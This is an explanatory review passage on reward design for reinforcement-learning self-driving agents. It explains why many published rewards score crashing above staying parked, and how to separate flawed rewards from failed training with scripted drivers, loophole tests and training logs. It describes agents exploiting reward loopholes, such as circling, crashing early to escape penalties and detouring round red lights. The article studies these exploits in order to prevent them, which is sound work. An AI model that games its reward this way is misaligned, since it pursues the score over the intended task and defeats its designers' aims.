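Under the intersection reward, driving scores higher than staying parked if the car completes more than 9.1/10.9, or 83.5 per cent, of its drives without crashing, so it can crash on almost one drive in six. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, the threshold is 96.2 per cent, or fewer than one crash in 26 drives. The seven failing rewards have no such threshold, because even a car that crashes halfway through every drive scores higher than a parked one. Knox and colleagues estimate that even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would still score higher than staying parked with a policy that crashed 2,000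 times as often as drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds.

A reward can pass this test and still be bad. The collision-only reward in *VLM-RL* passes, with 0 for parking and −1 for a crash, but it produced cars that hardly moved. The test also can't detect a reward that favors driving in circles, because it only compares crashing with staying parked.

### What trial and error removes before publication

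Most of these rewards rank a crash above staying parked, yet Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. They attribute this absence to trial and error during development. The only learned loophole they identify is a mild one, in which Jaritz and colleagues' racing agent stays in the middle of the road.

The eight teams that described their design process each wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This process would quickly eliminate a reward that led cars to crash at once or never move. The failed version would usually go unreported, since papers describe the reward that worked.

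The same procedure does little to correct crash tolerance. The nine rewards in the table include those of seven of the eight teams, and five of those seven still score a crash above staying parked. When an agent usually reaches its destination, its designer has no reason to check how the reward compares those two outcomes. The procedure has therefore removed many visible failures from the published literature, but not the reward errors that never showed up in a particular agent's behaviour.

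Knox and colleagues also worry that tuning can fit the reward too closely to one set-up. They suspect that designers often train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, so its behaviour under the finished reward may differ. Comparisons between algorithms also tend to favour the one used to tune the reward. In Pan and colleagues' merging experiment, for example, a designer who tuned the reward with a small network would have missed the loophole that appeared with larger networks.

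The choice of test roads also matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for driving scenes likely to expose mistakes in a reward. In one case, an automated car crashed on a road with only two human-driven vehicles, a scene that counted as easy by a simple measure of difficulty. A designer who tests only on scenes that look difficult can miss such a crash. The method recovered good rewards faster than picking scenes at random or picking the hardest ones. The experiments used a simulated designer with a known correct reward, so they don't show how much the method would help a person.

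In 2021, Knox and colleagues called tuning a reward based on agents' performance "ill-advised". In the journal version, they say only that the practice "has unexamined consequences", and they accept two kinds of tuning. Designers may tune a separate shaping reward, because it is part of the training method. They may also change the main reward if watching the agent has changed their understanding of good driving. On this view, a designer who had overlooked the harm of blocking a slip road may add a penalty for it, but may not halve the collision penalty to make an algorithm learn faster.

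Some discarded versions are described outside papers' main results. The ring-road agent's early crashes appear in a project's web documentation, and Srinivasan and colleagues mention their overcautious car only to explain why they changed its reward. These remarks show that such failures happen during development but not how often, because the drafts that worked and some of the failures went unrecorded.

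Failed reward drafts are easier to count when a program writes them. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, had generated for 20 robot tasks requiring fine manipulation. Agents earned high rewards while failing the task with 10.4 per cent of Eureka's rewards and 4.7 per cent of URDP's. Another 21.2 and 12.6 per cent, respectively, gave so little guidance that agents neither earned reward nor succeeded. These figures don't apply to driving rewards written by people, and the paper presents a competing method. But they suggest that drafting and discarding rewards can produce many failures that never appear in the finished work.

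Three of the survey's five authors later studied the practice directly with Booth and others in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). The dangers named in its subtitle are overfitting and invalid task specifications. Papers on reward design still cite it, most recently *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

### Later reviews and newer rewards

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) changes the survey's result in retelling it. It describes a car that is blocked by an obstacle and may choose to crash because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Knox and colleagues' test contains no obstacle, and in five of the seven failures a parked car loses nothing by waiting. The review's explanation does fit the roundabout reward, under which ten seconds of waiting loses as many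 points as a collision.

Abouelazm and colleagues also note that a fixed collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. For example, two of the nine rewards in the table have a penalty of 10. About a metre of driving makes up for it in the reward from Chen and colleagues, but no amount of driving does in the one from Isele and colleagues. The review cites a dozen papers that use a fixed penalty and calls for a framework for validating rewards.

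*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison of two drives to many by measuring how closely a reward's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's. According to the paper, this measure can be misleading if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really want.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program checks those rules against a model of the car and returns examples of any violations, so the designer can correct the reward before training. In the paper's example, safety takes priority over progress and comfort, and no reward should increase once the car is in an unsafe situation. That rule wouldn't be enough to pass Knox and colleagues' test of whether a reward ranks staying parked above crashing, because a car that has already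 earned 625 points keeps them when it crashes unless the penalty cancels them.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the survey with newer rewards, but the test is easy to apply to some of those already described. Jaeger and colleagues' reward gives up to 50 points for half a route and subtracts 1 for a collision, so crashing halfway scores up to 49 points more than staying parked. Under the *SceneFactory* reward, a car that crashes halfway along a 250-metre route gets about 244 points, compared with 45 for one parked in the middle of its lane for the whole episode. Both rewards fail, like the older ones, because the car gains far more points on the way than it loses in the crash.

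The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* ranks parking above a crash. It has no progress term, so a crash halfway returns −0.75 and parking returns 0. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a reward has to be lenient about crashes or the agent will learn not to move. They reply that the leniency a learner needs depends on how well it already drives, so it belongs in the training method and not in the definition of good driving. The self-play agents almost always reached their goals, which shows that a reward can rank parking above a crash and still produce agents that drive. But that reward is lenient in another way. Without discounting, driving has a higher expected return than parking once more than about 43 per cent of drives succeed, if the rest end in a single collision.

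## How can one tell a flawed reward from failed training?

When a trained car parks or crashes, the developer has to decide whether to change the reward or the training. Longer training makes an agent better at exploiting a flawed reward, while rewriting a sound reward to help a struggling learner can introduce a flaw. Comparing the return from parking or crashing with the return from driving well usually settles the question, and developers can do much of this before training starts.

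### Scripted drivers

The developer writes a few short programs that drive badly in known ways and one that drives well, runs them in the simulator and adds up the reward each one earns. The table shows the totals for the 250-metre route under three reward functions, each with an arrival bonus of 10.

| Scripted driver | −0.1 per step, −10 for a crash | 1 per metre travelled, −5 for a crash | 1 per metre nearer, −1 per metre farther, −1,000 for a crash |
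|---|---|---|---|
| Park until step 500 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash at step 20 | −12 | 15 | −980 |
| Circle until step 500 | −50 | 300 | at most 20 |
| Arrive at step 250 | −15 | 260 | 260 |

The living penalty gives the highest return to crashing early, and the reward for metres travelled gives it to driving in circles, so both rewards need correcting before any training. Arriving earns the highest return only under the reward for getting nearer to the destination.

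After training, the developer turns off exploration noise and adds up the agent's reward on the same routes. If the agent drives badly but scores higher than the script that reaches the destination, the reward is flawed. If it scores lower, a higher return was possible and training failed to find it. For example, a car that is rewarded for getting closer to its destination but stays parked scores 0 when it could have scored 260.

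A reward can be flawed even if the agent scores low on it. A car that stands still when rewarded for metres travelled earns 0 instead of 260. Its training has failed, but better training would probably teach it to drive in circles.

A scripted policy that reaches the destination is easy to write for an empty road but hard to write for traffic, where a recorded human drive can replace it. 1Cademy's *Optimization Verification for Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions*, which summarises advice from the book *Machine Learning Yearning*, describes this version of the test for an agent that performs worse than a human pilot. The algorithm needs improvement if the human's trajectory earns more reward than the agent's, and otherwise the reward function needs improvement.

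The developer should repeat the calculation for the shortest and longest routes. Under the living penalty in the table, an agent that completes a 100-metre route scores 0, well above the −12 for an early crash, but on any route longer than 220 metres, crashing early scores higher than arriving.

Discounting can change which policy scores highest, so the returns need to be recalculated with the discount factor used in training. At γ = 0.99, completing the 250-metre route scores highest even with this living penalty. An agent that trains with that discount factor and still crashes early has therefore failed to learn, although the undiscounted reward is also flawed.

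Some bad drives are too rare to appear in a few test runs. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising episodes. They distinguish functional faults, such as a collision, from reward faults, in which the return falls below a set threshold. An episode can contain a functional fault and still earn a high return, as when a car ignores stop signs and arrives sooner. Such an episode may indicate a flawed reward, whereas a collision with a low return points to poor training. On two simple standard problems, the search found significantly more functional faults than random testing with the same number of episodes. The paper uses motorway driving only as an illustration.

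Readers can compare returns only if a paper reports them. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely, three reported returns. Most of the eight used other measures to evaluate their agents, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from imperfect optimisation.

### Removing only the bad behaviour

In the loophole test proposed by Knox and colleagues, the developer takes a recorded drive, changes it as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. Because the test starts from what the agent did, it can catch behaviour that nobody thought to script, such as the Tartu cars' detour round red lights.

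Suppose a car on the 250-metre route drives two laps of a circle with a 10-metre radius at 6 m/s and then arrives. The laps add 126 metres and 21 seconds, and cutting them out leaves the ordinary 25-second drive. Another car drives 100 metres and then stays stopped until the time limit. In its edited version, the car continues at 10 m/s instead of stopping, and arrives.

| Recorded drive | Reward (plus 10 for arriving) | As recorded | Edited | Likely fault |
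|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laps, then arrive | 1 per metre travelled | 386 | 260 | Reward |
| Two laps, then arrive | 1 per metre nearer, −1 per metre farther | 260 | 260 | Neither drive preferred |
| Park after 100 metres | 0.1 per step | 50 | 35 | Reward |
| Park after 100 metres | 1 per metre travelled | 100 | 260 | Training |

Because the scores are tied, the reward gives the car no reason to circle and, without discounting, no reason to hurry. Even a small penalty per time step would make the direct drive score higher.

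Discounting makes circling more attractive near the end of a drive, so the diagnosis can depend on where the agent circles. Under the reward per metre travelled at γ = 0.99, two laps at the start lower the value of the drive from about 93 points to 64, which suggests that training failed. Two laps ten metres before the destination raise the value of the rest of the drive from about 19 points to 55, which suggests that the reward is flawed.

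The edited drive has to be one the car could make. In traffic, other vehicles would react to the change, so it is safer to restart the simulator from the moment the behaviour began and let a script or a person drive from there. The developer also has to be sure the behaviour was unwanted, since standing still is correct at a red light.

A feasible change in behavior may be beyond the agent's current ability. For example, a large collision penalty can keep an agent parked if it still drives poorly. To check for this, one can test a version of the policy saved before the car stopped moving. If that version earns a lower average return than parking, the agent has settled into a local optimum. If it earns a higher return, training has replaced a better policy with a worse one, which suggests unstable learning or a bug.

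### What to record during training

Cars that behave quite differently can earn the same average return. All four groups in this table average 120 points under a reward of 1 point per metre travelled, minus 5 for a crash and plus 10 for arriving.

| What the cars do | Average length (steps) | How drives end | Points for distance, crashes, arrival | Distance along the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
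| Crash halfway | 125 | 100% crash | 125, −5, 0 | 125 m |
| Drive 120 metres and park | 500 | 100% time limit | 120, 0, 0 | 120 m |
| Circle at 2.4 m/s | 500 | 100% time limit | 120, 0, 0 | under 20 m |
| Arrive in 6 of 13 drives, never move in the rest | 385 | 46% arrive, 54% time limit | 115, 0, 5 | 115 m |

The crashes and the arrivals can be identified by how the episodes ended. The circling cars and the parked ones have identical reward terms, so only the distance along the route separates them. If the distance term keeps rising while progress along the route doesn't, that is a sign of circling, shuttling back and forth or weaving widely.

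The average return can rise while the agent's driving gets worse. With the living penalty of 0.1 per step and a collision penalty of 10, an agent that crashes at step 100 has a return of −20. If it learns to crash at step 20, its return rises to −12. Summing each reward term separately reveals the cause, because the living penalties shrink from 10 points to 2 while the collision term stays at −10. Episodes also become 80 per cent shorter. With a survival bonus, the warning sign is instead that episodes grow longer until nearly all end at the time limit.

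None of these logs would show that a car drove round a red line and then arrived normally. They record only what the developer thought to measure, so it is still necessary to watch some of the drives.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends plotting the shaped return and the task return side by side during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return falls, the agent is learning to collect the shaping rewards at the expense of the task. He also suggests choosing rewards whose return is easy to interpret. If the reward is −1 per step and the episode can end only at the goal, the average return is minus the average number of steps taken to reach it. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of winning, so 0.46 means the agent wins 46% of the time.

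### A tutorial in which the training broke down

Sometimes the logs show that learning has failed, so one cannot yet judge the reward. *Longer-term model results*, part of an online tutorial by Kinsley and Kukiela, describes a car in CARLA that always drives at full throttle and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. It earned 1 point for each frame above 50 km/h, lost 1 for each slower frame and lost 200 for a collision, which ended the episode. They trained it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

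The estimates and the training error both grew out of control. If γ was 0.99, no drive could have a return above 100 points or below −200, so estimates outside those limits must be wrong, whatever the car does. Comparing value estimates with the largest and smallest possible returns is a useful check on training under any reward.

Kinsley and Kukiela blamed the runaway estimates on the size of the collision penalty relative to the other rewards. They considered dividing all three rewards by 200, which would have kept the ranking of drives the same. If that had fixed the problem, it would have been good evidence that the scale of the rewards was disrupting training. Instead, they reduced only the collision penalty, from 200 to 1. This largely stopped the runaway estimates, but it also changed which drives score highest, so the experiment can't distinguish a flawed reward from failed training.

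The new penalty was no larger than the loss for a single slow frame. Suppose the car needs four seconds to reach 50 km/h and the simulator runs at 15 frames a second, roughly the tutorial's target. The car loses 60 points while accelerating and needs another four seconds to earn them back. Any drive that ends in a collision within about eight seconds scores lower than an immediate crash, so an agent early in training had a reason to crash at once. A car that could stay on the road at speed would still earn far more by continuing to drive.

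With the smaller penalty, the agents still repeated a single action whenever random exploration was switched off. The tutorial doesn't report which action or how those drives ended. A car that turned constantly would probably have crashed quickly, which the reward now encouraged, while one that went straight would have earned points until the first bend. Three scripts, each repeating one action, would have shown how much reward these policies could earn compared with a recorded drive with proper steering.

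Kinsley and Kukiela next gave the network the car's speed as an input, which helped a little, and then switched to a smaller network, with 3 million parameters instead of 23 million. The smaller network became their best model, and its average reward rose fairly steadily over 125 hours of training. But they also tried other rewards, and their best agent used one weighted by time, so the smaller network may not explain all of the improvement. The runaway estimates are clear evidence of training trouble, but the repeated action could have come from the training, the reward or both.

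### Trying another algorithm

Retraining with the same reward but a different algorithm can help separate these causes. If the bad behaviour disappears, the original training was probably at fault. If several algorithms learn it, as in the ring-road project, the reward or the simulator is more likely the cause, although algorithms can also share a weakness such as poor exploration.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how much a reward's apparent quality depends on the learner. They used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible, but it becomes thirsty at random and can't eat while thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the agent's four possible states, in which it is either hungry or fed and either thirsty or not.

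They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one training setting and ranked them again. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11, and changing the discount factor gave between 0.04 and 0.12. The learning-rate result is easier to interpret, because a new discount factor can also change which policy is best. Comparing four algorithms on 107 rewards written by people gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

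Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and train an agent on this task. Sixteen of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. Most of these faults were hard to spot because they depended on the distance between food and water. 25 rewards worked with food and water at adjacent corners, but only 14 also worked with them at opposite corners. A driving reward that is correct only on short routes has the same fault.

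Most of the participants judged how good each situation was without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time. One chose values that look sensible individually: −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step, much as a parked car collects a survival bonus.

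Fifteen of 22 participants had tried and discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps over the whole of training and chose one that kept it fed for about 1,000. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting the reward to an algorithm. The count may overstate the problem, because a discarded reward had to do better with only one of the three algorithms, and the researchers replaced the participants' own training settings with standard ones.

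The study covers one toy task, but its way of checking rewards is worth copying. The task is small enough for a program to calculate a nearly optimal policy from the known rules, so if that policy behaves badly, failed training can't be the reason. A full driving simulator is far too large for this calculation, but a designer could do it for a crude model of the road, with the 250 metres divided into short cells and a few possible speeds. That would find the model's best policy without guessing which bad drivers to script.

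### Scoring a reward against people's preferences

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turns the comparison of scripted drives into a single number. A person says which of two drives is better, for many pairs, and a program checks which drive in each pair has the higher return. If A pairs agree and D disagree, the coefficient is

(A − D) / √((A + D + T₁)(A + D + T₂))

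Here T₁ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and T₂ is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If a person ranks the four scripted drivers from best to worst as arrive, park, circle, crash, the living penalty scores about −0.18, the reward for metres travelled scores 0, and the reward for getting nearer scores at least 0.67.

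The coefficient gives every disagreement the same weight. In the paper's driving example, a successful drive returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes in one drive out of ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, although most people would prefer parking. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. A reward whose only error was to rank parking above a successful drive would also score 0.67, although it would favour a car that never moves. The developer therefore needs to see which pairs disagree.

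In one study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two rewards for the food-and-water task. They were right 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when a chart showed where the rankings differed. But the expert ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so the study didn't test whether a person's judgements would be as reliable.

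In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the coefficient on the harder task of setting a reward's weights. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land on a pad. One of the researchers had judged pairs of recorded landings, and all participants could see the return their weights gave each landing in a pair. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

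The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The control group's average and standard error would be the same if one person's reward had worked every time and the other four people's had never worked. Participants who saw the coefficient reported about 30 per cent less mental workload, but they adjusted their weights almost as often as the control group (44 times on average, compared with 50).

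To avoid this manual tuning, Muslimani and colleagues trained a program to choose weights that maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Gran Turismo 7, they gave it pairs of solo drives in which the faster lap counted as better. It raised the weight on progress from 1, the default, to 7, and agents trained with the new reward averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 276.0 for the default reward. Because the preferences came from lap times, the result shows that the method can recover a known goal, but doesn't test it on human opinions about safe driving.

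A high coefficient also doesn't show whether training will succeed. The reward for getting nearer ranks the scripted drivers almost as a person would, but because its collision penalty is 1,000, an agent that can't yet drive can learn to stand still.

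## Which changes to the reward prevent these failures, and what do they cost?

A collision penalty of 1,000 ranks the drives correctly, but an agent early in training can still learn not to move. Other changes to the reward have similar side effects, because a term that makes one failure score worse often makes another score better. Researchers have tested some of these changes by removing a single term, while the case for others is based on arithmetic.

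### A larger collision penalty

A larger collision penalty stops an agent from crashing to escape a living penalty, but it can also make the agent learn caution first. *BXRL* (2026) describes a single example run on a simulated multi-lane road in which the collision penalty dominated the reward. In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival measure rose from 0.04 to 0.37, then reached 0.85 by four million steps. Despite the dominant penalty, the agent then learned to speed up and hit other vehicles more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the extra collisions removed.

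*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trains a car to recover from a skid without hitting anything. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, which the paper attributes to an overly cautious policy. Halving the weight on progress also lowered it, and halving the weight on stabilising the car lowered it most. The original weights beat every alternative, but the designers may have tuned them for this algorithm, so the result is weak evidence against larger safety weights in general.

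The choice of events to penalise can also matter. *MindDrive* (2025) trains a driving model that chooses among a few high-level commands, and adds penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. The stop-sign penalty improved overall performance significantly. According to the paper, this is because the penalty is closely tied to a single command, "stop", so the model can easily learn which choice caused it. The penalty for leaving the route improved the balance between decisiveness and caution but restricted exploration.

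Some penalty is usually necessary. In *CIRL*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018) first trained a CARLA agent to copy human drivers and then improved it with reinforcement learning. They tested several versions of the reward on one-turn routes in a town the agent had not seen.

| Reward | Success in training weather | Success in new weather |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71% | 82% |
| Without the speed term | 20% | 14% |
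| Without the off-road and collision terms | 31% | 28% |
| Everything divided by 10 | 52% | 68% |
| Everything multiplied by 10 | 70% | 82% |

Without the off-road and collision terms, the agent still lost its future reward when a crash ended the episode, but it received no penalty for driving on the pavement or in the opposite lane. In the fourth row, dividing every reward by ten left the ranking of all drives unchanged, yet success fell by 14 to 19 points, so part of any drop in these tests can come from the training.

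*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) also sets the collision penalty to zero and trains each method three times. Its own method, which uses a vision-language model to judge danger, had the fewest extreme collisions, but two earlier methods matched or beat it at navigation. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the penalty because all the methods were trained without it.

Raising one penalty also changes its size relative to the others. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. Under these penalties alone, a car that must either hit another vehicle or drive onto an empty verge loses fewer points by hitting the vehicle.

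If a crash doesn't end the episode, the agent can't escape later penalties by crashing. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach a goal among pillars, with a small penalty for each step. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without the paper's extra safety term ended up colliding every time. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars and subtracted 0.2 points for each step it spent inside one. They describe the collapse as a failure to learn, but a policy that collided to escape the step penalty would look the same, and the paper doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

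### Rewards that never go below zero

The ring-road project took the opposite approach and removed the negative rewards. In *Reward Redesign*, J is the sum of the weighted squared errors at one step, and the old reward was −J/100. The new reward is

r = max(Jmax − J, 0)/Jmax

where Jmax is the largest possible value of J. With four vehicles, three of them count toward the speed error, and each can be off by at most 15 m/s, which gives 3 × 15² = 675. The gap error contributes at most 0.5 × 20² = 200 and the acceleration at most 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, so Jmax is 875.9.

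Perfect traffic now earns 1 per step. A typical step, which earned −0.5 under the old reward, has J = 50 and now earns 0.943. If every car on the ring is stopped and the learning car has exactly the desired gap, J is 675 and the reward is 200.9/875.9, or about 0.23. The table gives the value of each behaviour from the present step onward, at γ = 0.99 and with no time limit.

| Behaviour | Old reward | New reward |
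|---|---|---|
| Drive as usual | −50 | 94 |
| Stand still at the desired gap | −675 | 23 |
| Crash now | −1 | 0 |

Crashing now ranks last instead of first because it gives up future reward. Since J never exceeds Jmax within the stated limits, the new reward is the old one multiplied by 0.114, plus 1. The added 1 is a survival bonus, which leaves a stationary car with a reward of 0.23.

An agent that can drive gains nothing by stopping, because driving earns four times as much reward as standing still, but an agent that is still learning might. At γ = 0.99, standing still is worth more than driving normally and crashing after fewer than 28 steps. Without discounting, in a 5,000-step episode, the learning agent would have to drive for about 1,200 steps before crashing to do better than standing still.

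The designer could remove this residue by setting Jmax to 675, so that a stopped ring gets zero reward. Flow's speed reward works this way, because its largest deviation occurs at zero speed. But every situation worse than a standstill then also gets zero reward, so the agent gets no guidance from the reward on how to leave the worst ones. Adding vehicles also shrinks the residue. With 22, the reward for a standstill at the desired gap is only about 0.04.

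A survival bonus is relatively safe on a ring road because there is no destination. On a route, arriving ends the episode, and at γ = 0.99 a car that drives perfectly would give up as much as 100 points of future reward. The survival bonus would then favour stopping short unless the arrival bonus were larger than that loss.

The project reports almost no results. *Reward Redesign* says the earlier safety layer "works" with the new reward, but gives no collision counts, speeds or learning curves. The main argument for the conversion is therefore the arithmetic.

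### An idle penalty

An idle penalty subtracts reward at every step the car is stationary. In the earlier example with a survival bonus of 0.1 per step and an arrival bonus of 10, parking returned 50 and arriving returned 35. An idle penalty above 0.03 per step makes arriving return more than parking. The penalty must be about 0.06 to prevent the policy of driving 249 metres and then parking, because that car stands still for only half the episode.

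A car can avoid a penalty for standing still by creeping or circling, and the penalty also applies when the car has to wait. In a reward without a survival bonus, a penalty of 0.06 per step adds up to 18 points during a 30-second red light, so the car scores higher by running the light unless the penalty for that is larger. Exempting stops at red lights and behind obstacles solves this, but it lets the car stay behind an obstacle indefinitely.

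The idle penalty is supported only by argument. Zhu and colleagues use one in *SceneFactory* but report no training run without it. The evidence for rewarding movement is better. When Liang and colleagues removed the speed term from the reward, success fell to 20 per cent or less, even though their agent had started from a policy that could already drive. They report only success rates, so it is unclear whether the cars stopped or failed in some other way. In the CARLA comparison described earlier, adding a speed reward to LORD got the cars moving but also led to many more collisions.

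A designer can also get a car moving without changing the reward. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier agent whose reward contained only penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Standing still would have been the best policy in traffic that reacts to the car. They say the agent learned to drive because its developers also trained it to copy human drivers, and because the traffic was replayed from recordings and ran into the car whenever it stood still.

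### A cap on the speed reward

If the reward keeps rising with speed, the agent can learn to drive recklessly. Srinivasan and colleagues' car, for example, accelerated until it crashed. Liang and colleagues cap the speed reward. While the car follows a lane, the reward per step equals its speed in km/h, up to 25 points. In turns, the reward rises to 20 points at 20 km/h and then falls, reaching zero at 40 km/h.

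Above the cap, driving faster shortens the trip without raising the reward per step. At ten steps a second and without discounting, a car following a 250-metre lane earns 9,000 points at 25 km/h and 4,500 at 50 km/h. Liang and colleagues used γ = 0.9, which gives the agent a horizon of only about one second, so the discounted return is the same at both speeds until the car is almost at the end of the route. With or without discounting, exceeding the cap gains nothing and may add risk.

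The cap doesn't prevent circling. The car in the earlier car-park example drove at 6 m/s (21.6 km/h), a speed that would earn nearly the full reward here.

A low cap can also leave a car much slower than the traffic around it. According to Jaeger and colleagues, Roach's reward trains it to drive at no more than 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), while other vehicles in their benchmark can reach 80 km/h. Other designs base the cap on the road. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), for example, stops counting progress beyond the distance that the speed limit allows.

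In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the movement reward stops rising at 2.5 m/s, but the car also earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, as much as 1,000 steps of the movement reward. The waypoints therefore reward faster driving, and the movement reward is only a small incentive to keep moving. No test of these designs removes only the cap, so the case for this remedy, too, rests on argument rather than experiment.

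### Signed progress

A signed progress reward subtracts reward for each metre the car moves away from its destination, so the car gains nothing by circling or driving back and forth. This has been proved, because signed progress is the undiscounted form of potential-based shaping.

The 2025 *Ethics-Aware* reward multiplies progress by 1 when the car is moving in the correct direction and by −1 when it isn't. Some newer designs don't penalize backward movement. The robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins* gets reward for moving closer to its goal and loses none for moving away, apart from a per-step penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* counts backward progress along the route as zero. A car can then reverse and be rewarded twice for covering the same metres, although it gets more reward by driving on as long as there is open road ahead.

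Subtracting points for backward movement doesn't guarantee that a loop earns nothing. Zhu and colleagues measure each movement along the nearest lane, in whichever direction leads toward the goal. Suppose three streets form a triangle with sides of 30, 40 and 50 metres, and the goal is far away in the direction of the longest side. If the code uses the straight-line direction to the goal, a car that takes the two short streets out and the long one back earns 70 metres of progress and loses 50. At 2 points per metre, it gains 40 points per lap. At 10 m/s, that is 3.3 points a second, compared with 20 for driving toward the goal, so the flaw hardly matters in *SceneFactory*'s 50-second episodes. Measuring progress as the decrease in remaining route distance at each step would fix it.

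With signed progress, a car that has to reverse loses reward before it can earn any back. Suppose a car at 1 point per metre reverses for 10 metres at 2 m/s to get round an obstacle, then covers those metres again at 10 m/s. With γ = 0.99 per 0.1-second step, it loses about 7.9 points and regains 5.8. Getting past the obstacle is worth far more, but an agent that has never done it has experienced only the loss.

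### Reward for route completion alone

Jaeger and colleagues' CaRL combines several of these ideas. With P for the penalty at the end of a drive, its reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − P

RC is the percentage of the route the car completes during that step. The factors p are 1 when the car drives well and fall below 1 when it breaks a soft rule, which is a rule the car may sometimes have to break to avoid a crash.

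| Soft rule in CARLA | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre, outside junctions | From 1 at the centre to 0 on the marking |
| Above the speed limit | From 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over |
| On course to hit something within a second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Uncomfortable acceleration or turning | From 1 to 0.5 for the next 500 steps |

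The episode ends after any of these serious violations: colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds. P is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other violations. A car that must either collide or leave the road therefore does slightly better by leaving the road, which is not the case under the *Ethics-Aware* penalties.

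A complete drive earns 100 points, however long it takes. Each stretch of route counts only once, so a second lap of a circle adds nothing. Waiting at a green light, which increased the total under Roach's reward, also earns nothing. Both exploits need a source of reward that never runs out, but a finite route provides only a limited amount.

The collision penalty P is small so that agents early in training aren't discouraged from driving. Jaeger and colleagues trained on 1-kilometre routes, where 10 metres of good driving earns enough reward to offset the penalty for one collision.

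Multiplying the reward's factors instead of adding them also removes the reward for standing still, because zero progress makes the whole product zero. In a variant for nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues added scores for safe distance, speed limits and comfort to route completion, with the benchmark's weights. Under this reward, a parked car scores perfectly on everything except progress and collects 11/16, or 69 per cent, of the maximum. When they tried it in CARLA, training got stuck on policies that didn't drive in preliminary runs.

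In nuPlan, the additive version scored about 2.5 points higher than the original, though it also trained on twice as much data. Jaeger and colleagues explain that cars start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so they can't avoid driving. They add that traffic may hit a stationary car, but this is a weaker reason, since they ignore collisions in training when the car is slower than 0.05 m/s.

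### CaRL's results

The main experiment compares CaRL's reward with Roach's composite reward, which sums terms for speed, position and orientation. Each driving score is an average over five training runs, and ± marks the standard deviation between runs.

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

CaRL's simpler reward does worse than Roach's with small batches, because it gives the agent less guidance, but far better with large ones. When each reward is used with its best batch size, CaRL leads by only 4 points, which is less than the spread between Roach's runs.

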